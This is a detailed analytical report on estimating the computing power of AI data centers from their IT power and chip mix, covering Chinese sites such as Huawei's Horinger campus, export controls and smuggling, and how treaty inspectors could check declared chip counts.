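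Before collecting more purchase evidence, an analyst can check whether the existing evidence is good enough by calculating H100e per megawatt for the most and least efficient chip mixes it allows, then comparing the ratio of those two figures with the ratio of the highest to the lowest power estimate. For Anthropic, the ratio is about 1.2 for the chip mix and 1.9 for power, so power is the larger source of uncertainty. If the company's fleet had instead been A100s and GB200s, with the A100s' share of power known only to be between 20% and 80%, performance would have ranged from 514 to 1,036 H100e per megawatt. That is a factor of 2.0, slightly larger than the factor for power, so dated purchase records would have been more useful than a better power figure.

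Unlike total FLOP/s, the number of chips in Anthropic's case depends heavily on the mix. The rough share that was good enough for estimating FLOP/s is therefore not good enough for checking a list of chips.

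## Chinese data centers, where the chip mix is hardest to know

Alibaba's data center at Zhangbei, in Hebei province, has 169 MW of IT power, according to Epoch AI's July 2026 entry *Alibaba Zhangbei*. That is 1 MW less than Huawei's site at Horinger, but Zhangbei's estimated computing power is 32,000 H100e, compared with 81,000 at Horinger. The estimates differ because Epoch AI assumes that Alibaba filled its buildings with Nvidia H20s, while Huawei used its own Ascend chips.

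The assumption is fairly safe for Huawei but much less safe for Alibaba. Purchase evidence, which narrowed the estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic, is weaker in China. American export rules have repeatedly changed which chips Nvidia can sell there, smuggled chips don't appear in sales figures, and buyers who feared a ban had good reason to stockpile chips.

### Which chips a Chinese site could hold

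Each change in the export rules left a different Nvidia chip in Chinese data centers. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese companies could buy the A100 until October 2022, when the United States began restricting chips based on their arithmetic speed and the speed of their links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links but roughly the same arithmetic speed as the A100 and H100. A year later the United States restricted those too. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had slower arithmetic, and sold it in China until April 2025.

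The H200, which IFP describes as essentially an H100 with more memory, may be the next chip to reach Chinese data centers. When ChinaTalk counted China's chips in April 2026, Chinese orders for the H200 were still unconfirmed and their regulatory status was unresolved. It belongs on the list of possible chips for any building that opened after that, but it doesn't change the ranges below because its speed and power rating match the H100's.

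Smugglers have brought chips into China that Nvidia could not legally sell there, mostly H100s and H200s in 2024, and B200s as well in 2025. Some developers have named restricted chips in their plans. Tom's Hardware reported on 39 planned Chinese data centers with a total of 115,000 Hopper GPUs. One of them would have 80,500, which would need about 117 MW of IT power. It is unclear whether the developers could get that many chips.

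The next table applies the conversion table to a site with 100 MW of IT power. It uses the GB200's figures for the B200, which slightly overstates the B200's speed.

| Chip | How it could have reached the site | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, A800 | Legal purchase until October 2022 (A100) or October 2023 (A800) | 108,000 | 34,000 |
| H800, H100, H200 | Legal purchase until October 2023 (H800), smuggling, possibly new licenses (H200) | 68,800 | 68,800 |
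| H20 | Legal purchase until April 2025 | 90,000 | 13,500 |
| B200 | Smuggling | 47,900 | 121,000 |
| Ascend 910B | Purchase from Huawei | 137,000 | 44,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Purchase from Huawei | 69,000 | 54,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Purchase from Huawei, from late 2026 | 56,000 | 28,500 |

If all of these chips are possible, the highest chip count is 2.9 times the lowest, and the highest FLOP/s total is 9.0 times the lowest. This is the strongest case for the common claim, but it depends on two chips.

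| Chips that remain possible | Count range | FLOP range |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 2.9 | 9.0 |
| All except the H20 | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| All except the B200 | 2.4 | 5.1 |
| All except the H20 and B200 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Huawei's chips only | 2.4 | 1.9 |

Ruling out the H20 cuts the FLOP range by more than half but doesn't change the count range. An H20 has 15% of an H100's arithmetic speed but needs perhaps three-quarters as much IT power, so it provides far less H100e per megawatt than any other chip, while its number of chips per megawatt is within the range of the others. Without the H20 and the B200, the two ranges are equally wide. For a site that could only contain Huawei's chips, the count range is wider.

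The power used per H20 is also uncertain. Globaia, which republishes Epoch AI's data, lists 213,211 H20s at Zhangbei, which works out to about 790 watts each, compared with 1,110 in the conversion table. At 790 watts, 100 MW of H20s would provide 18,900 H100e, and the full FLOP range would narrow from a factor of 9.0 to 6.4.

Power figures are harder to find for AI chips from several other Chinese companies. ChinaTalk's totals imply an average of 0.13 H100e per chip for Baidu's Kunlunxin, 0.15 for Alibaba's T-Head and 0.26 for Cambricon. The average T-Head chip is therefore about as fast as an H20, and would lower the bottom of the FLOP range only if it needed more power than an H20. Quartz (2026) reported in April on a new data center in Guangdong with 10,000 of Alibaba's Zhenwu chips. If they are as fast as T-Head's average, the site has about 1,500 H100e.

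These averages may soon be out of date. DIGITIMES's *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (2026) reports Iluvatar CoreX's claim that its Tiangai 300 beats the H200 on selected benchmarks. Iluvatar's earlier chips average about 0.18 H100e. If the new chip also matches the H200 in peak arithmetic, a single figure for Iluvatar chips could be wrong by a factor of five or more.

### Alibaba's H20s and ByteDance's possible Ascends

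The usual method of matching a building's opening date to recent chip sales doesn't fit Zhangbei well. Epoch AI thinks three buildings there were running by September 2025 and three more by January 2026. Nvidia had stopped selling H20s in April 2025, so Alibaba would have had to store some of its H20s for at least eight months or move them from older buildings. This is possible, since the 213,000 H20s at Zhangbei would be about 14% of the total that ChinaTalk thinks Chinese companies bought.

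Epoch AI made a different assumption about another site that opened at about the same time, a campus in Inner Mongolia where four buildings began operating between July and December 2025. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates 221 MW and 123,000 H100e for the campus, assuming the chips are Ascend 910Cs. The user may be ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, but Epoch AI marks this as speculative.

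If the assumptions were swapped, the estimates would be about 94,000 H100e for Zhangbei and about 42,000 for Ulanqab, reversing the sites' ranking with no change in the satellite images.

A site's location doesn't settle which chips it holds either. Caixin Global (2026) describes AI training moving west for cheap energy while inference stays in the east, close to users. The big western sites might therefore hold chips with high arithmetic throughput, but TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia for inference.

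### The Horinger study

Huawei's campus at Horinger has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings, so floor area is little help in locating the AI chips. Cottier and Bye looked at the cooling equipment instead. In the North zone, one building had three cooling towers and a few small chillers on its roof, and the building beside it had no visible cooling equipment, so they left out the whole zone. Two buildings in the South zone and two in the West zone had dense cooling, enough for 286 MW of computing equipment.

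They then looked for signs that the four buildings were running. In one image, the fans on several cooling towers had colored "ghosts", a sign that they were turning. Another image showed what looked like water vapor above a tower. Three buildings appeared to be operating, and a local government notice suggested that the fourth was complete but not yet in use.

To identify the chips, Cottier and Bye used Huawei's sales from four months before each building opened. This gave a mixture of 910Bs and 910Cs for the first building and only 910Cs for the later ones. The total in operation is about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs. The table shows how much each building adds in Epoch AI's timeline for the site.

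| Building | Operating from | IT power (MW) | H100e | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | June 2025 | 42 | 19,000 | 450 |
| 4 | May 2026 | 45 | 22,000 | 490 |
| 5 | August 2026 | 83 | 40,000 | 480 |
| **Operating now** | | **170** | **81,000** | **476** |
| 2 | December 2026 (forecast) | 46 | 23,000 | 500 |
| 6 | February 2028 (forecast) | 135 | 37,000 | 270 |

The four-month lag is a guess, but it barely affects the FLOP/s total. If Building 1 took longer to fill and contains only 910Bs, the site's total FLOP/s would be about 3% lower. Its chip count would be about 20% higher, because a 910B needs roughly half as much power as a 910C.

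The buildings that hold only 910Cs average about 490 H100e per megawatt, compared with 557 at Ulanqab, which supposedly has the same chips. The ratio is 1.14, the same factor Epoch AI uses for equipment outside the servers. Its calculations for the two sites probably treat that equipment differently, so the gap may not reflect a physical difference.

Horinger's estimate also includes an allowance for empty racks, and Ulanqab's entry doesn't mention one. With the same allowance and overhead, Ulanqab would have about 82,000 H100e, almost the same as Horinger. Ulanqab and Huawei's campus at Wuhu are the only Chinese sites that Cottier and Bye found likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, and whether Ulanqab ranks above Horinger may depend on these assumptions.

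#### How much of the interval comes from power

The 90% interval for Horinger's computing power runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, a factor of 3.9. Uncertainty about power alone would give a factor of about 2.4. If we approximate by adding the squared logarithms of the factors, power accounts for about 40% of the total and everything else for about 60%. Without the uncertainty about power, the interval would span a factor of 2.9.

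Even complete uncertainty about the mix of 910Bs and 910Cs would contribute only about 2% of the total uncertainty. The chips add uncertainty mainly because it is unclear how fast a 910C is and how much power it needs.

Rack occupancy is another large unknown, because the 76% figure describes the wider Horinger New Area, a development zone that includes other companies' data centers. If Huawei's own racks were full, the operating buildings would have about 107,000 H100e. The published interval extends further down (a factor of 2.3) than up (1.7), so a calculation that assumes symmetrical errors can only give a rough split of the uncertainty.

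Chip supply is another check on the estimate. Cottier and Bye put total sales of the 910C at 907,000 by the end of March 2026, so Horinger would have used about 11% of them by August. That share is plausible for Huawei's flagship site, but twice that share would be plausible too.

### The gap with Colossus 2

SpaceX's Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, is the largest AI data center in the world by computing power. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts it at 1,112,000 H100e on 946 MW of IT power. Amazon's campus in Indiana uses more electricity, at 1,037 MW according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, but relies on less efficient Trainium2 chips.

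Colossus 2 has 13.7 times Horinger's computing power, and this gap divides neatly into two parts:

13.7 = 5.6 (IT power) × 2.5 (performance per watt)

Power accounts for more of the gap in computing power between Horinger and Colossus 2 than chips do. If Huawei's Horinger site used the same chips as Colossus 2, it would have about 200,000 H100e, still 5.6 times less than Colossus 2. If it had Colossus 2's 946 MW and kept its present mix of chips, it would have about 450,000 H100e, or 2.5 times less.

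Splitting the gap by number of chips instead of by power can make chip quality and quantity seem about equally important. Colossus 2 has about 440,000 GPUs, 3.9 times as many chips as Horinger, and each is 3.5 times as fast. But each also needs about 1.4 times as much power, which the split by power takes into account.

Colossus 2's total computing power is more certain than how its gap with Horinger divides between electrical power and performance per watt, because SpaceX disclosed the chips. Its securities filing lists about 110,000 GB200s and 210 MW of "compute power" for the first phase. Epoch AI takes the 210 MW to be the power of the servers alone and adds 14% for the other computing equipment, giving 239 MW. If SpaceX's figures already covered all the computing equipment, the whole site would have about 830 MW. The gap with Horinger would still be 13.7 times, but it would divide into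 4.9 times the power and 2.8 times the performance per watt.

Most of the uncertainty in the total gap comes from Horinger. Colossus 2 could have 8 to 31 times as much computing power as Horinger, depending on where Horinger falls within its interval.

### Why a building of newer chips adds so little

Epoch AI expects Horinger's 135 MW Building 6 to contain Ascend 950DTs. Although the 950DT is newer than the 910C, the building would provide only about 270 H100e per megawatt, little more than half as much as the site's 910Cs provide.

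The 950DT is slower than the 910C at 8-bit arithmetic if we count the 910C's integer speed. In its comparison of Huawei and Nvidia, Epoch AI explains that Huawei shrank the two logic dies in each package from about 665 to 400 square millimeters. Smaller dies are less likely to have defects, which matters because Huawei now depends more on SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer with a less mature process than Taiwan's TSMC. The 950DT has 60% as much logic silicon as the 910C and about 65% of its 8-bit speed, so performance per square millimeter has hardly changed.

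The forecast for Building 6 implies 1,780 watts for each 950DT, 13% more than the roughly 1,570 watts for each 910C elsewhere on the campus, although a chip with less silicon would normally need less power. If power had fallen in proportion to silicon, a 950DT would need about 940 watts and provide about 535 H100e per megawatt, slightly more than a 910C. That wattage is probably too low, since the new chip's faster memory and links also use electricity. To match the H100e per megawatt of the 910Cs at Horinger, a 950DT could use no more than about 1,035 watts. Even on the lower reading of the forecast, where 135 MW is enough for all 100,000 chips, each would use 1,350 watts.

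The choice of number format also puts the 950DT at a disadvantage. In 8-bit floating point, which the 910C has no hardware for, Horinger's 910Cs would provide only about 245 H100e per megawatt, and the 950DT would provide about 10% more. In 4-bit formats, a 950DT can do 2,000 trillion operations a second, while a 910C would have to run at its 16-bit speed of about 780 trillion. The newer chip would then do more than twice as many operations per megawatt, even at 1,780 watts.

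The forecast combines a generous score for the old chip with a high power figure for a new one that Huawei had scheduled for the last quarter of 2026, so the evidence doesn't show that Huawei's chips are getting less efficient. For a building full of 950DTs, measuring the chip's power would improve the estimate more than another satellite image would.

The estimate for DeepSeek's planned site depends on the same figures. Its 160,000 950DTs would equal about 81,000 H100e, the same as Horinger today, but could need between 216 and 285 MW. Because DeepSeek wants the chips for inference, where 4-bit formats are common, H100e may understate their value to the company.

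### How many chips China has

ChinaTalk's count is the most detailed public estimate of China's chip stock by type. It uses Epoch AI's sales data for legal Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips and simulations for smuggled ones.

| Type of chip | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 and A800 | 319,000 | 101,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI250X and MI308X | 36,000 | 22,000 |
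| Smuggled Nvidia chips | – | 452,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 202,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 499,000 |
| Other Chinese chips | 1,195,000 | 204,000 |
| **Total in China** | – | **1,820,000** |

ChinaTalk's headline figure is higher, at 2.8 million H100e, because it includes about 1.03 million that Chinese companies rent in other countries, mostly in Southeast Asia. Those chips add to the computing power Chinese companies can use for training, but they don't use electricity in China, so the lower figure is the right one to compare with Chinese data-center power.

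H20s make up nearly a third of the chips in China but only about an eighth of the computing power. They use between a third and two-fifths of the IT power of the chips listed in the conversion table. All the listed chips together average roughly 380 to 455 H100e per megawatt, which is a reasonable starting point for a Chinese site when an analyst knows nothing else about it. OpenAI's fleet averaged about 890 at the end of 2025.

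Smuggling is the least certain part of the table. ChinaTalk's 90% range for it runs from 193,500 to 1,345,000 H100e, a factor of 7, while the range for legal sales is much narrower, at 395,000 to 570,000. Adding one newly reported case raised the central estimate of smuggling in 2025 alone from 240,000 to 312,000. In that case, executives at Supermicro, a server maker, had allegedly planned to supply Chinese buyers with $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips.

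The table is also several months old. With Cottier and Bye's figure of 907,000 for the 910C, the total would be about 2 million H100e by the end of March 2026. It would change far more if the United States exported three million H200s to China in 2026, a scenario the Council on Foreign Relations considered. Those chips would add 3 million H100e, more than the whole stock in the table, and would need about 4.4 GW of IT power.

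#### Huawei's output in 2026

Huawei will probably be the largest source of new Chinese-made chips. Epoch AI estimates that it will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, up from about 800,000 chips in 2025. Tom's Hardware puts the 2025 figure at about 812,000.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that sits next to the processor, limits how many chips Huawei can make, so Epoch AI built up its estimate from Huawei's sources of memory:

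- 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, which use a slower kind of memory that Chinese companies can make in quantity
- 430,000 Ascend 910Cs, with HBM that Huawei stockpiled before export controls or obtained through smugglers in 2025
- 240,000 Ascend 950DTs with Chinese-made HBM
- 80,000 Ascend 950DTs with HBM smuggled in 2026

The total of 1.5 million agrees with a *Wall Street Journal* report of Huawei's own plans, but Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate "highly speculative". The split between the 950PR and the 950DT matters because the 950PR has only 40% of the 950DT's memory bandwidth, although the two have the same processor and so count equally in H100e.

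The 880,000 figure also includes the generous score for the 910C. Counting only 8-bit floating-point arithmetic would lower the total to about 710,000 H100e. Nvidia's estimated 2026 output of 23 million H100e is far larger than either figure. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) attributes the gap to Nvidia producing about four times as many chips, each roughly seven times as fast.

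Nearly all of Huawei's chips should end up in Chinese data centers. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that Huawei has put off selling them abroad. The 2026 output would need between 2.1 and 2.5 GW of IT power, depending on the figure for the 950s. DeepSeek's 160,000 chips would be half of the year's 950DTs, which helps explain why the timing of its project depends on Huawei's production.

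### What the official exaFLOP/s figures count

Chinese officials publish national computing totals in EFLOPS, or billions of billions of operations a second. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports an official AI computing total of 788 EFLOPS in June 2025, measured in 16-bit floating point. Dividing by the H100's 989 trillion operations a second gives about 800,000 H100 equivalents (H100e).

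This conversion is correct only if the official total excludes sparsity, and some conversions evidently include it. Tom's Hardware describes a data center in Xinjiang with 24,000 petaFLOP/s (24 EFLOPS), "said to be equivalent" to about 12,000 H100s. That is 2,000 trillion operations a second per H100, which is the chip's 16-bit speed with sparsity. Without sparsity, the same total would equal about 24,000 H100s. If the national figure of 788 EFLOPS includes sparsity for every chip, it equals only about 400,000 H100e.

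A more recent official figure is hard to reconcile with the first. A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to a government speech that put China's AI computing at 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025. If this is also in 16-bit without sparsity, it equals 1.61 million H100e, about 12% below ChinaTalk's total for chips in China. But China would have had to add some 800,000 H100e in six months to reach it. That is about as much as ChinaTalk's 2025 estimates for the 910C and smuggling combined, and most of those chips would have needed to start running in the second half of the year. The research firm IDC had projected only 1,037 EFLOPS for the end of 2025. Officials may have changed what they count, or included chips that owners bought earlier and had only just installed.

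A company's exaFLOP/s figures need the same care. Huawei's planned Atlas 950 SuperCluster would have 524,288 Ascend 950DTs. Tom's Hardware (2025) gives its speed as 524 EFLOPS in 8-bit for training and 1,000 EFLOPS in 4-bit for inference. Dividing the 4-bit figure by an H100's 16-bit speed would overstate the cluster's size, at about a million H100e. Dividing the 8-bit figure by an H100's 8-bit speed gives about 265,000.

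### Larger systems and cheap power

Comparing single chips may be unfair to Huawei. Patel and colleagues argue that its advantage is in the whole system, and that China has enough electricity to tolerate less efficient chips. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) also suggests that China's huge expansion of power generation could help it narrow the AI gap with the United States.

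The argument about larger systems has some merit. Chips working on the same model often have to wait for data from one another, and faster links reduce the waiting. Nvidia connects 72 GPUs at full speed within a rack, while Huawei's CloudMatrix connects 384 chips. Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, will connect 8,192. Epoch AI says connecting chips is arguably where Huawei competes best. Larger systems could particularly help models made of many small "expert" networks, because Huawei could spread the experts over more chips and give each chip less to do.

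In a system of 8,192 chips, Huawei can't give every pair a full-speed connection, so it groups the chips into racks of 64 and pods of 1,024, and data that travels between distant chips may hit congestion. Good results depend on software that keeps most traffic local, and Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips. For now, Epoch AI thinks Huawei's chips probably perform worse in practice than you would expect from their H100e.

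Connecting chips into larger systems doesn't change a peak-capacity estimate much. A SuperPoD's 8,192 chips total about 4,100 H100e whether or not they are connected. Better links raise the share of that peak that a developer can use. If anything, large systems slightly reduce the peak that fits in a given building, because optical links and extra switches use power that could run more chips.

Cheap electricity affects the estimate by making it practical to build sites with more megawatts, and each site's computing power grows in proportion. However, extra power can make up for less efficient chips only if there are enough chips to use it. A site with Horinger's chip mix would need about 2.3 GW and 1.5 million chips to match Colossus 2, but Huawei had sold only 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026.

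Tom's Hardware notes that China can build a 1 GW data center much faster than it can make the chips to fill it. Filling it with Huawei's 910Cs would take about 690,000 chips, most of the company's output for 2025. Construction is also cheaper in China, where ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* puts the cost of a 400 MW data center, without the computing hardware, at about $2.4 billion, compared with $4 billion in the United States.

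A Chinese company therefore loses less by building early and leaving part of a data center empty. Many American developers are short of electricity, so they have a strong incentive to use every megawatt, and their cooling capacity is a fairly good guide to the number of chips they have. In China, cooling capacity is closer to an upper limit on the number of chips. A building with enough cooling for 100 MW of 910Cs would hold about 69,000 of them if full, but only 52,000 at the occupancy reported for Horinger.

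## Checking a country's declared chips against its data-center power

Suppose a treaty requires a country to list the AI chips at each of its data centers. An analyst who has estimated a site's IT power from outside can test the list in three steps:

1. Multiply the declared number of each chip by its IT power per chip, and add up the results.
2. Subtract that total from the site's estimated IT power.
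3. Convert the remainder into chips and into H100e, once for each type of chip that the country might have left off its list.

The third step needs both units because the same unexplained megawatts can mean many weak chips or fewer strong ones.

### A declaration of 200,000 A100s

A country might declare 200,000 A100s at one site. They would provide 63,000 H100e and, at 926 watts each, need about 185 MW of IT power. If an analyst estimates the site's IT power at 250 MW, the declared chips leave 65 MW unexplained.

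| If the other 65 MW powers | Undeclared chips | Undeclared H100e | Increase over the declared H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100s | 70,000 | 22,000 | 35% |
| H100s | 45,000 | 45,000 | 71% |
| GB200s | 31,000 | 79,000 | 125% |

If the estimate is exactly 185 MW, the declared chips would account for all of the site's power, but the declaration could still be false because the site could contain different chips. The same power could run about 89,000 GB200s, which would provide 224,000 H100e, 3.6 times the declared amount. It could also run 167,000 H20s, which would provide only 25,000 H100e.

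The remainder can also be negative. If the site has only 100 MW, about 92,000 of the declared A100s can't be running there. They may be in storage, or the country may have moved them to a site it didn't declare. An analyst who looks only for excess power would miss this.

### How small a discrepancy the test can detect

The expected draw of 185 MW is itself uncertain. If the multiplier for overhead outside the servers is between 1.00 and 1.35 rather than 1.14, the 200,000 A100s could need 162 to 219 MW. That range is wide enough that even an analyst who knew the site's IT power exactly could not detect an unexplained 20 MW.

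If the check missed 20 MW of GB200s, it would miss about 24,000 H100e of computing power. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations. At half their peak 8-bit speed, these GB200s would reach that limit in about 12 hours.

From outside, the test is much coarser, because Epoch AI expects one in five of its own IT power estimates to be wrong by more than a factor of 1.4. If the errors are independent and roughly lognormal, an analyst who wants an honest declaration to fail only one time in twenty must set the threshold at an estimated power about 60%, or 110 MW, above the expected draw. The 65 MW remainder in the example is well below that threshold, and an honest declaration would produce one at least as large about one time in seven.

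| What the analyst knows | Smallest remainder that fails the test | The same power in GB200s |
|---|---|---|
| An outside estimate of IT power | 110 MW | 130,000 H100e |
| Exact IT power | 34 MW | 41,000 H100e |
| Exact IT power, and the overhead to within 5% | 9 MW | 11,000 H100e |

These remainders would trigger an alarm, but they are smaller than the amounts a country would be afraid to hide. A country hiding 110 MW would pass about half the time, because the outside estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. The check would catch a violation nine times out of ten only if the hidden chips drew at least about 235 MW, which is more than the declared chips draw.

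Adding up many sites reduces the relative error, since some power estimates will be too high and others too low. For ten sites like this one, the total would fail the test at an excess of about a quarter instead of 60%. But a quarter of 1,850 MW is roughly 450 MW, enough to power more than 500,000 H100e of GB200s. Errors in the overhead factor also don't average out if every building has the same servers.

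Checking a national total also requires the analyst to find every site. Epoch AI estimates that its data-center database covered 46% of the world's operating AI computing power in early December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Missing sites lower the estimated power and so hide undeclared chips. If the country's register gives locations, as the draft treaty would require, it is better to test each listed site on its own and treat the search for unlisted sites as a separate task.

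#### Innocent reasons for a remainder

A site can appear to have excess power even when its owner has declared every chip. If the analyst starts from 259 MW of facility power and assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 when the true value is 1.4, the estimated IT power will be 216 MW instead of 185 MW, a false excess of 31 MW. Empty racks can have a larger effect. If the building has enough cooling for 244 MW of equipment but is only 76% full, as at Huawei's Horinger site, an honest owner will appear to have 59 MW of undeclared chips.

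Spare cooling can be even larger. One Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has 210.5 MW of cooling, but Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives each building at the site only 79 MW of IT power. Whatever the reason for the gap, someone who assumed that all this cooling served chips could accuse Google of hiding well over 100 MW.

### What inspections and records can settle

Physical access removes some of these errors, but which ones depends on the kind of access. If the analyst knows a site's power, counting the chips can indicate their type. If inspectors find 200,000 chips at a site with 185 MW, there are about 926 watts per chip, which fits an A100. If they find 89,000, there are about 2,090 watts per chip, which fits a GB200. A count would therefore catch a country that had replaced all its declared A100s with GB200s at constant power.

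A partial replacement is harder to detect. If the country replaced 20,000 of its A100s with the same number of GB200s, the site's computing power would rise from 63,000 to 107,000 H100e. But the chip count would remain 200,000, and the expected draw would rise by only 23 MW, well within the uncertainty about overhead.

Checking the models of a random sample of chips would reveal whether the country had replaced some of its declared chips with GB200s. If one chip in ten is a GB200, a sample of 29 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If the country replaced only one chip in a hundred, inspectors would need to sample about 300, which is still few for a site with 200,000 chips. The difficulty is making the sample random, so inspectors must choose the racks themselves. They must also examine the hardware instead of trusting what its software reports.

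Sales records show which chips a country could own, but not where they are. They also leave out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e were smuggled into China through the end of 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's ownership data to suggest that about a million chips worldwide might have no known owner. Even if that count is right, it only loosely limits the chips' computing power, because a million A100s provide 315,000 H100e and a million GB200s provide 2.5 million.

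| Possible error | Physical count | Random sample of chip models | Sales records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number of chips at the site | Settles it | No help | Limit the national total |
| Wrong type of chip | Helps if the power is known | Settles it for all but rare chips | Show which types are plausible |
| Declared chips in storage or elsewhere | Shows that they are missing | No help | Show that someone bought them |
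| Wrong overhead outside the servers | No help | No help | No help |
| An undeclared site | No help | No help | May show that chips are missing |

Inspectors need power meters to determine the overhead factor. They could measure it directly by comparing the power entering a representative hall with the power reaching its servers. Both readings would have to be taken while the chips were running near their maximum.

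### How quickly estimates age

A correct estimate becomes outdated when the owner changes the chips. The building may look the same from outside, and the new chips may use no more power than the old ones.

The usual figure for efficiency gains, 40% a year, dates back at least to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), which measured 16-bit operations per watt for leading GPUs and TPUs and found that efficiency had doubled every two years. Epoch AI's chip overview, updated in November 2026, repeats the 40% but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which implies a gain of only 29% a year. At 40% a year, efficiency would double in about 2.1 years. The overview's example, a threefold gain from the A100 in 2020 to the B200 in 2024, works out to 32% a year.

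Complete systems have improved in computing power per watt more slowly than the best chips. According to Pilz and colleagues, the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year while their power use doubled each year, which implies that performance per watt rose about 25% a year. A range of 25% to 40% a year is therefore reasonable. At those rates, a megawatt of new chips would provide 2.0 to 2.7 times as much computing power as a megawatt of chips that were new three years earlier.

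These trends describe new equipment. A data center filled in 2021 becomes more efficient only when its owner replaces equipment, so the analyst also needs to know how long chips stay in place. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. This suggests when an owner might want to refit a training site, but it isn't a replacement schedule, because chips remain useful for other work after that. An analyst who assumes that a four-year-old data center still has its original chips needs recent evidence that it does.

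Power figures also go out of date, often faster than information about chips. Epoch AI found that the record for IT power at a single AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024 (2.3-fold growth a year). Epoch's overview of its data-center database lists Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW and 1.475 million H100e, while the database entry for the site lists 946 MW and 1.112 million. The difference presumably reflects another phase of construction. For a site that is still growing, a new satellite image may improve the estimate more than new information about chips would.

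### What Rubin's "5.4 times" measures

Announcements about new chips can make estimates seem to go out of date faster than they do. Epoch AI reports Nvidia's claim that Rubin delivers 5.4 times Blackwell's performance per megawatt, but doesn't say how performance was measured. The same multiple appears in SemiAnalysis's *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026), where it refers to the speed of text generation, measured in output tokens (pieces of text) per second per megawatt with the language model DeepSeek R1.

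The article's introduction says that Rubin's advantage is over the GB200, but its detailed comparison gives 5.4 as the advantage over the GB300 when each user receives 300 tokens a second. The GB200 can't reach that speed. A system that answers each user faster has to serve fewer users at once, which lowers its total output. At 300 tokens a second, the GB300 is at its limit, which inflates the ratio.

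| Rubin's advantage per megawatt | Compared with | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| At most 3.3 times | GB200 | Peak 8-bit operations per second |
| About 2 times | GB300, July 2026 software | Text output at up to 100 tokens a second per user |
| About 4 times | GB300, July 2026 software | Text output at about 200 tokens a second per user |
| 5.4 times | GB300, July 2026 software | Text output at 300 tokens a second per user |
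| 10 times | GB200, 2025 software | Text output at about 150 tokens a second per user |
| Up to 30 times | GB300 | Text output in long coding tasks |

The first row follows from the conversion table. The 10-fold figure, which NVIDIA used to promote Rubin, comes from a test by CoreWeave. Ibarra and colleagues point out that the test compares the new system with year-old results for the GB200, whose software has since improved. The 30-fold figure is from NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*.

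An estimate of peak FLOP/s should leave out the text-output figures. If the site in the example held Rubins instead of A100s, its 185 MW would provide at most about 740,000 H100e. That is almost 12 times the declared 63,000, so confirming the chip type is much more important with Rubin, even without the larger text-output multiples.

### Google Omaha and thresholds in megawatts

Google's Omaha site shows how much the chips can change while the buildings stay the same. Epoch AI assigns 79 MW of IT power to each of the five buildings.

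| Building | Operating from | H100e added | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 | 510 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 | 610 |
| 3 | June 2026 | 111,000 | 1,410 |
| 4 | January 2028 (forecast) | 304,000 | 3,850 |
| 5 | July 2028 (forecast) | 401,000 | 5,080 |

The site now has 199,000 H100e on 237 MW. Epoch AI expects it to have 904,000 H100e on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028, which is 4.5 times the computing power on 1.7 times the electrical power. Building 5 alone would have ten times the computing power of Building 1.

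This forecast is much more optimistic than the general trend. It requires performance per megawatt to grow by about 87% a year between Buildings 3 and 5. At 40% a year, the site would reach about 610,000 H100e, roughly three times today's total. Buildings 4 and 5 are also uncertain, since their land was cleared but still empty in May 2026. However, the forecast assumes the old chips stay in place. If Google refitted the first three buildings to match Building 5, the site would have 2 million H100e on the same 395 MW.

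A rule that used megawatts in place of FLOP/s would miss most of this growth. At Omaha's present average of 840 H100e per megawatt, a limit of 400 MW corresponds to about 336,000 H100e. In 2028, the site would have 2.7 times that amount and still comply with the limit.

Koopmanschap and Barten list two proposals with limits in FLOP/s. Anthony Aguirre's would prohibit clusters above 10²⁰ FLOP/s and regulate those above 10¹⁸. The proposal by Andrea Miotti and colleagues would prohibit clusters above 10¹⁹ and regulate those above 10¹⁷. The next table converts these limits into IT power, assuming they refer to 8-bit operations. If they refer to 16-bit operations, every figure except the limit doubles.

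| Limit (FLOP/s) | H100e | Power in A100s | Power in H100s | Power in GB200s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 50,500 | 148 MW | 73 MW | 42 MW |
| 10¹⁹ | 5,050 | 15 MW | 7.3 MW | 4.2 MW |
| 10¹⁸ | 505 | 1.5 MW | 730 kW | 420 kW |
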